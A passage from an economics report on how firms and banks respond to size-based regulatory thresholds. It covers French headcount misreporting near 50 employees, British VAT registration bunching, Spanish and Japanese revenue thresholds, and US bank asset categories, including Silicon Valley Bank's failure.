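They then compared the two figures firm by firm for 2002 to 2015. Only 10% to 20% of firms had declared exactly the number the payroll records implied. About half declared too few employees even at sizes where they had no obvious reason to. Many of these discrepancies were small, and forgotten trainees or careless rounding could explain them. But the share of firms that under-reported rose to about 70% close to 50 employees.

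Carelessness cannot easily explain that rise, and the size of the errors also suggests intent. The share of firms that under-reported by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, and the share that under-reported by exactly two jumped among firms with 51, so both groups reported 49. The same pattern continued at larger sizes until the error exceeded 20 employees.

Askenazy and colleagues tested whether the spike could be real, with errors in the payroll records spreading it out. If so, some firms with a true size of 49 would appear in those records as 50 and others as 48. The first group would seem to under-report by one employee and the second to over-report by one, so over-reporting should also jump at 48. The researchers looked for this jump and did not find it.

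### Why a false headcount was useful

Firms risked little by reporting a false headcount on a tax return. The tax authorities generally did not use the figure to calculate what a firm owed, so they had little reason to check it. Labour inspectors looked for undeclared workers, but the workers left out of the headcount were declared, and their employers paid their wages and social contributions as usual. The national statistics office trusted the figure so little that from 2008 it used payroll data instead wherever it could.

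Firms benefited because employees could see the declared headcount but not all the data needed to calculate the firm's size under the labour code. That calculation requires each employee's hours and contract type, and until 2016 unions and staff did not have access to the full information. An outside auditor did, but only if a works council had appointed one, so employees needed a works council to find out whether they were entitled to have one. The declared headcount was public. Firms filed it with the commercial courts, and websites showed each firm's size band for free.

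In practice, a firm's duties appear to have depended on the headcount it declared publicly. Among firms that declared just under 50 employees, about 25% had a works council a year later, compared with about 60% of those that declared just over 50. The share did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents as measured by payroll records. Even among firms with around 70, more than half had not reported an election to the authorities. Profit sharing followed the same pattern.

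One court case shows how hard the rules were to enforce. A firm paid no profit share for 2005, saying it was too small. It later grew and acquired a works council, whose auditor concluded in 2009 that the firm had been large enough to owe one. The auditor counted 50.31 employees for November 2004 and 50.00 for January 2005, while the employer's expert counted 49.98 and 49.67. The employees sued that year, and France's highest civil court accepted the auditor's figures in June 2017.

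### What this does to the cost estimates

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that evasion could explain their results. They argued that a worker with a contract and pension rights is hard to hide, and that France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. These are good arguments against the idea that firms kept workers off the books, but the firms that Askenazy and colleagues describe only had to enter a wrong number on a form that no inspector checked.

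Garicano and colleagues also pointed to a rise in investment per worker just below 50 employees, as if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. Firms would have no reason to misreport investment, but the researchers divided it by declared headcount. A firm with 52 employees that declares 49 will therefore appear to invest 6% more per worker than it does. The same problem affects the higher productivity they found just below the threshold. It may also affect the results on innovation, because Aghion and colleagues, too, placed firms by their tax headcount.

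Garicano and colleagues also checked whether groups were splitting themselves into subsidiaries. Splitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the bulge and the drop appear among independent firms. But when they added up the employees of each group, the break at 50 was weaker than for independent firms, which they took as a sign that some groups do split.

Their best defence is that they had already tried the payroll records. For 2002, they estimated a labour cost of 2.0% from tax returns, 2.1% from payroll headcount on 31 December, and 2.2% from full-time equivalents. The estimates are close because they rely much more on the drop beyond 50 employees, which also appears in the payroll data, than on the spike. Misreporting does not explain that drop well, since a firm with 300 employees will not declare 49.

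The payroll estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, though. For full-time equivalents, the standard error is half the size of the estimate, and the model must allow for about twice as much measurement error as in the tax data. Without a clear spike, there is also much less evidence linking the drop to the 50-employee threshold, so the result depends on the assumption that French firm sizes would follow a straight line without the duties. If the line bends for some other reason, the method will count the bend as a cost of regulation.

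Non-compliance also changes what makes up the cost of crossing the threshold. Garicano and colleagues assume that every firm above it carries out the duties, but many firms did not even hold works council elections. Askenazy and colleagues do not conclude that the duties are free, since firms that thought so would hardly bother to under-report their headcount. They do not estimate a new total cost, partly because a manager may resist a works council to protect his own authority, regardless of its effect on profits.

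Direct comparisons by Askenazy and colleagues suggest a moderate effect. In the payroll data, firms that declared 49 employees grew no more slowly than those that declared a few more. They also followed firms that actually had 50 to 54 employees. Ten years later, those that had declared fewer than 50 were almost as likely as the others to be above the threshold and to declare it. Under-reporting seems to have been largely a way to postpone the duties. But the two groups had grown at very different rates beforehand, so the comparison does not show what under-reporting caused.

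Firms that declared 40 to 49 employees did make more profit, about €6,400 per employee against €5,300 above the threshold, a gap of some €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. That looks too high, because they put the council's budget at €29,000, while 0.2% of a payroll of roughly €1.5 million is only €3,000. With that correction, the two duties explain about €30,000, of which some €20,000 is profit sharing. Profit sharing transfers money from owners to staff, so an estimate that counts all of the firms' costs as waste overstates the loss to the country.

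### Too many firms between 30 and 50

Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) repeated the comparison with newer data in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, a study for France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister's office. They counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns. But several measures based on payroll data showed no marked excess of firms just below the threshold, either among independent firms or among members of groups. They consider the payroll figures clearly better because a third of tax returns leave the headcount blank.

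They did find a fainter effect further from the threshold. They fitted a straight line, again on logarithmic scales, to the numbers of firms with 12 to 150 full-time equivalents, leaving out the range from 30 to 70 because the threshold might have distorted it. Between 30 and 49, there were on average about 4,370 more firms than the line predicts. If all of these extra firms had grown past 50, France would have had 15% more firms above the threshold in 2018. Firms in this range also grew a little less. Of the firms with 46 to 49 employees in 2015, 39% reached 50 within three years, while 48% of firms with 56 to 59 reached 60.

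Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the threshold may discourage firms long before they reach it, but add that other economic or social causes could produce the same excess. The notch model gives their suggestion little support, since a firm that wants to avoid the duties can grow to 49 employees and has no reason to stop at 35. An owner who dreads the threshold might still stay well below it, but only interviews could establish how common that is.

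The researchers also looked for three ways firms might grow without crossing the threshold. Independent firms were no more likely to join or form a group as they approached 50 employees. Firms near the threshold did not have unusually many machines per worker, or unusually many trainees, apprentices and subsidised workers, who do not count towards it. The researchers had no suitable data on subcontracting, which an earlier study of French industry between 1984 and 2003 had identified as a way to avoid the thresholds. The excess was larger among members of groups (24%) than among independent firms (13%), so it is too early to rule out restructuring.

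### Five years above the line

Supporters of the PACTE law of May 2019, a broad reform meant to help companies grow, cited the high estimates of the threshold's cost. Since January 2020 the law has grouped most size thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and applied a single counting method to many of them. The count comes from payroll returns, and the bodies that collect social contributions send it to each firm. A false headcount on a tax return should no longer help a firm avoid duties that use this count.

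Under the law, a firm now counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. If it falls below for one full calendar year, the duties lapse and the five-year count starts again.

This makes hiring a 50th worker much less costly, since the duties are at least five years away and a firm that passes the threshold only briefly will never face them. But employees of a growing firm may wait five years for a profit share they would previously have received much sooner. The reform left some important duties under the old labour-code count, including those on the social and economic committee, which has replaced the works council, and the appointment of union representatives.

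The reset gives firms a new reason to manage their headcount. A firm that grows to 60 employees in January 2021 and stays there becomes liable in 2026. If it instead cuts its headcount to 49 throughout 2025, it can return to 60 the following January and remain exempt until the end of 2030. With the invented costs used earlier for the firm with 49 workers, staying below the threshold every year was worthwhile only for firms with a natural size of up to 58. Dropping below it one year in five would be worthwhile for firms of up to 71 if dismissing and rehiring people cost nothing extra. In reality, dismissing and rehiring are expensive, so the firms most able to use the reset are probably those whose headcount is already close to 50 or fluctuates a lot.

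The reform has so far had little visible effect on firms' actual size. Mikayelyan and colleagues found a similar excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees before and after 2020. More firms grew across the thresholds in 2021 and 2022, but more firms of other sizes grew too, most likely because the labour market was strong.

Declared size has changed more. In 2016 the tax returns contained 39 firms with 50 or 51 employees for every 100 with 48 or 49. By 2022 the figure was 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that owners may worry less about the threshold now that they have a five-year grace period, or that firms copy the official headcount they have received since 2018. The second explanation fits the timing slightly better, because the ratio was already rising in 2018 and 2019.

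These figures cannot show whether firms use the reset, because the data stop in 2022. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 did not complete its five years until the end of 2024.

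## Revenue thresholds in British, Spanish and Japanese tax

French firms could understate their headcount on a tax return because hardly anyone checked it. Revenue should be harder to understate, because customers may have kept records of their purchases. A firm's annual sales determine whether it must charge value-added tax (VAT) in Britain and whether a special unit checks its tax returns in Spain. In Japan, they determined whether it could use a generous formula to work out its tax. Economists found firms bunching just below the sales threshold in all three countries.

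### What it costs to register for VAT

A British business must register for VAT once its taxable sales over the previous twelve months exceed £90,000. The government raised the threshold from £85,000 in April 2024. A registered business adds VAT to its prices, usually at 20%, passes it to the tax office (HMRC) and reclaims the VAT it has paid on its own purchases. It must charge VAT on all its taxable sales, including the first £90,000, so the threshold is a notch.

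The cost of crossing depends on who the customers are. In HMRC's *Qualitative research on VAT registration findings* (2024), a plasterer explains that VAT would turn a £1,000 quote into £1,200, and that the job would then go to an unregistered rival who still charged £1,000. Suppose such a plasterer takes £90,000 a year and spends £18,000 of it on materials, including £3,000 of VAT. These figures are invented, and they assume that households refuse to pay more than before:

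| | Not registered | Registered, sells to households | Registered, sells to builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | £90,000 | £90,000 | £108,000 |
| VAT he hands over | none | £15,000 | £18,000 |
| Materials, including VAT | £18,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| VAT he reclaims | none | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Left for him | £72,000 | £60,000 | £75,000 |

If his customers are households, he loses £12,000 a year and would need to do 20% more work to make up for it. Registered builders can reclaim the £18,000 he adds to their bills, so they don't mind paying it, and he ends up £3,000 better off.

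This explains why many small firms register before they have to. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, studied the tax records of almost a million British companies from 2004 to 2015. On average, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway. Their model reduces the choice to one number:

T = (1 − Δd)(1 + Δc)^(e − 1).

Δc is the proportional increase in a firm's costs from VAT it cannot reclaim. Δd is the share of demand the firm would lose by adding VAT to its prices, and e measures how sensitive customers are to price. A firm registers voluntarily if T is at least 1, and otherwise has a reason to stay below the threshold. For example, if unreclaimed VAT adds 10% to a firm's costs and e is 3, the firm registers if charging VAT would reduce demand by no more than about 17%.

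### How many British firms hold back

To measure bunching, Liu and colleagues counted the companies in each £1,000 band of turnover. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold and used it to predict how many companies would otherwise have been close to it. The excess below the threshold was 1.36 times the number they would expect in an average band. It was spread over about £14,000 of turnover, so that range held roughly a tenth more companies than predicted. The true response is probably larger, because the turnover figures come from corporation tax returns and include exports and exempt sales, which do not count towards the threshold.

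Firms with the most to lose from registering bunched the most. Among companies predicted not to register voluntarily, the bunching estimate was 0.5 in the industries that sold least to households and about 1.4 in those that sold most. It reached 1.7 in the most competitive industries, where raising prices is hardest. Among companies likely to register voluntarily, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 regardless of who their customers were.

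These figures leave out sole traders and partnerships. Tax Policy Associates, which included them, estimated an excess of over 26,000 businesses below the threshold in 2018–19, fewer than half of them companies. HMRC figures for 2021–22, published in *The VAT cliff edge*, show 21,752 businesses within £1,000 below the threshold and 10,096 within £1,000 above it.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's economic forecasts, published the latest official estimate in *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023). It estimated that 23,000 firms were capping their turnover to stay below the threshold in 2017–18, and forecast that 44,000 would be doing so by 2025–26. It expected the turnover they gave up to rise from £110 million to £350 million, or about £8,000 per firm. These forecasts may be too high, because the OBR assumed that the threshold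 would stay at £85,000 until March 2026, and it has since risen to £90,000.

### Less work or hidden sales

The missing £350 million could be work that traders turned down or sales that they hid from HMRC. Liu and colleagues did not estimate how much of the bunching came from each, because nothing in the British system allowed them to separate the two cleanly. They did find a hint of hidden sales among unregistered companies, whose costs, including wages, rose sharply as a share of turnover just below the threshold. A company that hid sales but declared its wages in full would show this pattern, and it has good reason to declare them, since wages reduce its corporation tax and HMRC receives separate reports of them. But a company that turned work away would also show the pattern for a while, because it cannot cut its wage bill immediately.

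In a later study, *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (2024), Liu, Lockwood and Tam concluded instead that firms near the threshold were probably doing less business. They used the yearly changes in the threshold to compare firms with the same turnover at different distances from it. Growth in turnover, which averaged 7% a year, slowed by up to two or three percentage points near the threshold. Growth in costs slowed too, though a firm that only hid sales would have no reason to buy less.

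In an HMRC survey reported by Tax Journal (2017), 20% of unregistered businesses near the VAT threshold admitted taking steps to stay below it. Of those businesses, according to figures quoted by Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 47% had closed the business or stopped advertising, and 21% had turned down work. But 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves, which lowers a plasterer's turnover and costs without reducing the amount of plastering he does. Another 10% had split the business, which also removes both sales and costs from its return. The survey supports the view that much of the response is a real reduction in activity, although people who hide sales from HMRC may not mention it in a survey that HMRC commissioned.

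### Spain's threshold for closer inspection

The Large Taxpayers Unit of Spain's tax authority puts extra resources into checking firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunch below €6 million and concluded that they do so to avoid the stricter enforcement. The study used financial statements from nearly all Spanish firms, according to an earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*.

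The bunching was stronger in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail. A paper trail should discourage cheating at firms of any size, but it discourages more when inspectors have time to check it. Suppose the chance of catching a false return equals the inspector's effort multiplied by the share of sales that someone else has recorded, and that the unit raises effort from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of being caught then rises from 2% to 6% in a sector where 20% of sales are recorded, and from 8% to 24% in one where 80% are. A firm with something to hide therefore has four times as much to gain from staying below the threshold in the second sector. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez likewise conclude that effective tax enforcement needs both monitoring and traceable records.

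British firms bunched most where they sold to households, which seldom keep invoices, so the pattern looks like the reverse of the Spanish one. Both thresholds are based on revenue, but crossing them has different consequences. By staying below the threshold, a British firm avoids charging a tax that its customers cannot reclaim, while a Spanish firm avoids an inspector who might compare its accounts with those of its customers.

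The Spanish pattern is good evidence of why firms stay below the threshold, but weaker evidence of how they do it. A firm could understate its sales, turn down orders or bill some orders through a sister company, and all three would be more worthwhile where inspection is more effective. The accounts also cover purchases, employees and payroll taxes (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2020), so researchers can look for firms whose costs seem too high for the sales they report. As with British wages, however, a firm's costs could also be high because it has cut its sales but not yet its staff.

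### Splitting firms in Japan

Japan introduced a form of VAT in April 1989, at a rate of 3%. Normally a firm paid the tax it collected on sales minus the tax it had paid on purchases. Firms with sales below ¥500 million (about $3.3 million) two years earlier could skip the second calculation. In most industries they simply assumed that taxed purchases made up 80% of sales, and so paid 3% of the remaining 20%. A firm that bought less than this kept the difference:

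benefit = 0.03 × sales × (v − 0.20),

where v is the true share of sales left after taxed purchases. With a v of 35%, about average for manufacturing, a firm just below the threshold gained some ¥2.25 million a year ($15,000). A firm with sales of nearly ¥1 billion gained nothing, unless it divided itself into two equal companies, in which case it gained about ¥4.5 million. As in the earlier example of firms with up to 98 workers, splitting extended the effect of the threshold to firms almost twice its size.

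Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, describes a likely case. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing through the lower house, a trucking group called S-Line founded a company with the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were ¥529 million, which would have put them over the threshold as a single company.

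To see how common this was, Onji first compared the sizes of about 14,000 companies in 1988 with those of about 16,000 in 1990, all listed firms or members of their groups. The concentration of companies at ¥500 million rose by 12.4%. Changes in the companies' industry, age, location and other characteristics explained very little of the increase. Onji also compared 1998 with 2000, when there was no tax threshold at ¥500 million, and found no such increase.

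Companies could have produced that pattern by selling less or by misreporting, so Onji looked for the new companies that splitting would create. Japan's economic boom was producing new companies of every size, so Onji tested whether new subsidiaries had become more likely to be small. Subsidiaries founded in the first two years of the tax were about seven percentage points more likely to have sales below ¥500 million than those founded before firms expected the tax. This implies that the tax explains 10.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991. A second method gave 12.7%.

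A split creates a new company, so this evidence distinguishes splitting from other responses better than the British or Spanish evidence distinguishes hidden sales from lost ones. But Onji inferred the splits from an excess of small subsidiaries rather than observing them. The shift in company sizes also was not visibly larger in industries with a high v, where the tax benefit was greatest, perhaps because firms there were harder to split. Onji did find that smaller parent companies became more likely to found small subsidiaries with a high v, which fits the tax explanation.

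Onji estimates that splitting cost the government ¥22 billion in 1990, only about 0.5% of the tax's receipts. The special treatment of small businesses cost ¥669 billion in all, so nearly all of that money went to companies that had not split to get it. The loss to the economy was probably smaller than ¥22 billion, since a firm would not spend more on a split than it saved in tax. Many groups seem to have separated their trucking operations, which can run fairly independently of the rest of a business. Japanese law treated some new companies as part of their parents, but firms could easily avoid this by changing how they financed or owned the new companies.

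### How revenue differs from headcount

A group can move revenue more easily than staff. It can bill an order through whichever subsidiary still has room below the threshold, whereas moving a worker usually takes a new contract. It can also send a March invoice in April. Britain limits the benefit of late invoicing by counting sales over any twelve months, so the delay usually only postpones registration. Japan based its exemption on sales two years earlier, so a new company, which had none, paid no VAT for its first two years. Onji noticed that groups founded slightly fewer small subsidiaries just before April 1989, perhaps because some waited to get the full two years free of tax, though the dip could be chance.

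Tax authorities can check revenue against other people's records, which is rarely possible for headcount. A registered business that reclaims VAT has an invoice from its supplier, which HMRC can compare with the supplier's own return. The check is weakest for sales to households, which are behind most of the British bunching. Online marketplaces can fill part of the gap. From October 2027, according to Legal 500's *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), they will have to collect the VAT on sales by registered British businesses, and by others that sell more than a set amount, proposed at £90,000, on one platform. A trader who sold £60,000 on each of two platforms would be well over the registration threshold, but neither platform would have to collect VAT unless the trader registered.

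Revenue also depends on prices and on how a firm does business. The plasterer who lets customers buy their own materials has a turnover of £72,000 instead of £90,000 for the same work. One business owner in HMRC's interviews called much of turnover "dead money" for this reason. Some owners preferred a threshold based on profit, but others thought that too complicated and too open to fraud. Inflation can also push a firm over a frozen threshold, and one owner had crossed it without the business really expanding.

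How a firm writes its contracts can matter even more. A taxi operator with £60 million in fares has £60 million in revenue if it sells the rides itself, but only £12 million if it acts as the drivers' agent for a 20% commission. The British government plans to charge VAT on the full fare when large operators act as agents. Its preferred threshold is £50 million in fares, so an operator could not get below it by changing its contracts. Any law with a revenue threshold, including the American AI laws that set one at $500 million, has to define what counts as revenue.

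### Why governments keep these thresholds

Small firms find VAT expensive to administer. Liu, Lockwood and Tam cite a survey in which small businesses spent an average of 45 hours a year on it, more than on any other tax. At £25 an hour, that would cost the plasterer £1,125. His £12,000 of VAT is much larger, but it is a transfer to the government, not a loss to the country. If a pound is worth 10% more in the government's hands than in his, the country gains £1,200 from registering him, barely more than his time is worth, and HMRC still has to process his returns. For a trader half his size with the same paperwork, registration would do more harm than good. (The hourly rate and the 10% are again invented.)

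Exempting small firms also gives up less tax than one might expect from how many there are. In Japan, 96.7% of businesses were small enough for the simplified scheme in 1989, but they made only 19% of sales. When an exempt firm sells to a registered business, the government still collects tax on the value of that sale later, when the customer charges VAT on its own, larger sales. For this reason, Liu and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is higher where small firms sell more to other businesses.

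Those who want a different threshold disagree about whether it should be higher or lower. According to a UK government paper, the Office of Tax Simplification found in 2017 that Britain's relatively high threshold distorted the growth of businesses. Liu, Lockwood and Tam argue for a higher threshold than the standard economic formula gives, because a low one holds firms back while they are still smaller. In a House of Lords exchange in March 2026, recorded in Hansard as *Small Businesses*, the minister Lord Livermore called bunching an inevitable result of having a threshold and said that raising it would cost significant revenue. Bunching on this scale is less likely if the tax phases in gradually, as it did for Japan's smallest firms in 1989. Firms with sales up to ¥30 million paid nothing, and the exemption tapered off between ¥30 million and ¥60 million.

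## Asset thresholds for banks

American bank regulators use thresholds mainly to identify banks whose failure would hurt people who have never dealt with them, whereas governments keep VAT thresholds largely to spare small firms paperwork. The regulators measure a bank's size by its total assets, the value of everything it owns, including the loans it has made.

A regulator cannot observe the damage from a bank's failure until the bank fails. The damage depends on how much other institutions have lent to the bank, how fast its depositors can leave and whether anyone else can take over its services. Total assets, however, are already in the accounts that banks file every quarter. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls asset thresholds objective, transparent and hard to get round, but warns of "cliff" effects where a rule depends on a single number. Many economists think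 that a bank's complexity and links to other institutions matter more than its size. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* defends assets as a simple substitute for both, provided that size correlates well with them.

It is hard to say where an asset threshold should go. When American banks are ranked by size, each is only a little larger than the next, so there is no natural gap between the dangerous banks and the rest.

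### The American thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set its main thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the second to $250 billion but allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion or more. In 2019 the Fed and two other agencies used this power to create four categories of large bank.

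| Total assets | Under the 2010 law | Since the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Cap on debit card fees, stress tests, a new consumer regulator | Threshold kept, some duties changed |
| $50 billion | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, Fed stress tests, plans for an orderly failure | No longer a threshold for these rules |
| $100 billion | No separate threshold | Category IV: Fed stress tests every two years, liquidity rules |
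| $250 billion | Still stricter capital and liquidity rules | Category III: yearly stress tests, tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion | No separate threshold | Category II: market losses on some securities reduce a bank's capital |

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses. A stress test estimates how much capital would remain after a severe recession. Category I is for the largest global banks, which regulators identify with a score. Total assets determine the category for most banks, but a bank can also enter Category II or III through other measures, such as $75 billion in cross-border activity.

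A bank cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting in two, as some Japanese firms did, because they apply to the whole banking group. A group with $16 billion of assets gains nothing by dividing them between two subsidiaries.

### Banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that investors' reactions to the law implied they expected it to cost banks above the thresholds more. Banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates on some loans. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that these banks were trying to avoid or delay the costs, or were accepting only growth profitable enough to justify them.

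Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, identified 93 banks that had grown to at least $8 billion before 2015. By the end of 2016, only three remained below the $10 billion threshold. The typical bank slowed its growth as it approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, then crossed it quickly by buying another bank. Its return on assets fell while it waited to cross.

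Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018) compared bank acquisitions before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. After the act, banks approaching $10 billion in assets became significantly more likely to buy another bank, paid more and chose larger targets. The 2021 paper found that the targets were also riskier, so the threshold gave some banks a reason to take on more risk, although the act was meant to make banking safer.

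A notch makes a jump more attractive than a small step. Suppose crossing $10 billion costs a bank $20 million a year, and the bank earns 1% on its assets. At $9.9 billion it earns $99 million. At $10.1 billion it would earn $101 million before the new costs and $81 million after them. It needs about $11.9 billion of assets to be as well off as before, and buying a $2 billion bank gets it there at once. (The $20 million is invented.)

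Timing also mattered, because the cap on debit card fees applied from July to banks that had more than $10 billion of assets at the end of the previous year. Crossing the threshold in January instead of December would postpone the cap by a full year. In 2013 Old National, an Indiana bank with $9.65 billion of assets, expected to stay below the threshold until the end of December, cross it in the first half of 2014 and reach $12 billion by the end of that year, according to Banking Exchange. A purchase due to close in the first quarter could take the bank over the threshold.

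The two research teams disagree about whether borrowers suffered. Bouwman and colleagues found the higher interest rates in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to a large borrower. Ballew and colleagues found no change in banks' total interest income or in the rates they offered on small construction loans. Lending to small businesses did not slow, and the banks seem to have held back mainly on buying securities. These results come from comparing banks of different sizes. When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimated effects stayed about as large but were no longer statistically significant.

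The threshold may not have cost banks much. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) cites an estimate by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, who inferred the cost from bunching, much as Garicano and colleagues did in France. They estimate that a bank just above $50 billion paid about $4 million a year to meet the Dodd-Frank requirements, only $1 million of it for requirements that began at $50 billion. If the bank earns 1% on its assets, $4 million is less than 1% of its profit. It is hard to see why banks would pay more for large, risky targets to offset such small costs. Either the estimate is too low, or the threshold mainly affected when banks made purchases they wanted to make anyway.

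### Moving the thresholds

The Cleveland Fed used quarterly data from 2016 to 2023 to study banks with assets of $40 billion to $60 billion. While the $50 billion threshold applied, about three-quarters of the observations in this range were below it. After the 2019 rules removed the threshold, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. This is good evidence that the threshold had been holding some banks back.

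Bunching then appeared below the new $100 billion threshold, where bank sizes had previously been spread fairly evenly. A fainter change appeared at $250 billion. However, few banks are this large, and each is counted every quarter, so a single bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would contribute 16 observations. Some banks still grew past the thresholds under the new rules. Five passed $100 billion, compared with four in the earlier years, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two.

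Some of these banks may have crossed the threshold because of inflation or the large deposits households made during the pandemic. Like Britain's frozen VAT threshold, a fixed dollar threshold gradually applies to more banks that have not grown relative to the economy. American GDP in current dollars has roughly doubled since 2010, so a $10 billion threshold that kept pace with it would now be around $20 billion.

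A package of House bills would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, which Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has called "a simple solution", according to Banking Dive. Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was developing its own proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The proposal would cover only rules that belong to the Fed alone, and Congress would have to change the thresholds it wrote into law.

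The Fed's capital proposals of March 2026 would adjust some dollar thresholds for consumer prices instead of GDP. If prices rise by 3% a year and real GDP grows by 2%, a $100 billion threshold reaches about $134 billion after ten years when indexed to prices and $164 billion when indexed to GDP. GDP is the better index if a bank's danger depends on its size relative to the economy. Either index would leave the notch in place, so banks would bunch at a higher figure.

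### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. That put it in Category IV, the least strict of the four regulatory categories. SVB had grown past the $100 billion threshold and had not held back its growth to qualify for Category IV.

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its unrealised losses eventually exceeded its capital. Federal insurance did not cover 94% of its deposits, so most depositors had good reason to leave as soon as they saw signs of trouble. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. SVB expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on 10 March.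 These figures come from The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

The trouble spread to two other banks, Signature and First Republic. The government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured ones, and the Fed set up an emergency lending programme for banks. Officials may have done more than necessary, but they plainly did not think the financial system could absorb SVB's failure without help.

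The Fed published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. He blamed SVB's managers for failing to control basic risks and the Fed's supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. He also wrote that contagion from SVB had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", meaning the 2019 categories (quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). On this account, asset size failed as a proxy for risk without anyone gaming it. Two banks with $209 billion of assets can carry very different risks if small savers fund one and a few thousand connected companies fund the other.

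Bowman, who succeeded Barr, puts more of the blame on supervision. In September 2026 she presented the first findings of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling, which the Fed had not published in full. According to those findings, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed, but did not force the bank to fix them. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the review attributed the delay partly to a culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could decide. The review found that the 2018 regulatory changes had not caused the delay.

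When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, so supervisors had noticed problems. Bowman argued in the speech *Modernizing financial regulation* that the number of findings had not made supervision effective.

Both sides have a stake in the answer. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website notes that Bowman voted for the 2019 rules and calls the review an attempt to shift blame away from deregulation. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also objected that Starling had ties to Randal Quarles, who was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when it adopted those rules. In *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, Campbell (2026) writes that the preliminary findings mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews.

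Bowman may well be right that supervisors could have prevented the failure with their existing powers, but that would not show that $250 billion was a good place for the main threshold. Stricter rules matter most when supervisors are slow, because a bank has to follow them even if no examiner insists.

A lower threshold would also have had limits. Only banks in Categories I and II must deduct market losses on securities available for sale from their capital, so SVB could have left these losses out even with $250 billion of assets. Moving the main threshold back to $50 billion would again have covered many banks with safer funding. A measure of uninsured deposits would have singled out SVB far better than total assets did.

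### The score for global banks

Regulators already combine several measures for the largest banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses 12 indicators to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity and cross-border activity.

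The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American version of the score, explains the calculation. For each indicator, a bank divides its own figure by a worldwide total and multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the worldwide total on every indicator therefore scores 200 points. Any American bank with 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk.

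American G-SIBs also calculate a second score and are subject to whichever surcharge is higher. The second score drops the category for services that are hard to replace and adds one for short-term wholesale funding, such as large deposits and overnight loans that can disappear in a panic. It multiplies most indicators by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with worldwide totals. If every large bank shrank by 10% on the measurement date to game the scores, their shares of the worldwide totals would stay the same, but their second scores would fall.

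Under the second score, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point every 100 points. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 632 has a surcharge of 3.5%, or $35 billion. If it lowers its score by three points, to the top of the band below, the surcharge falls to 3%, or $30 billion. The bank can then fund the other $5 billion by borrowing, which banks generally find cheaper.

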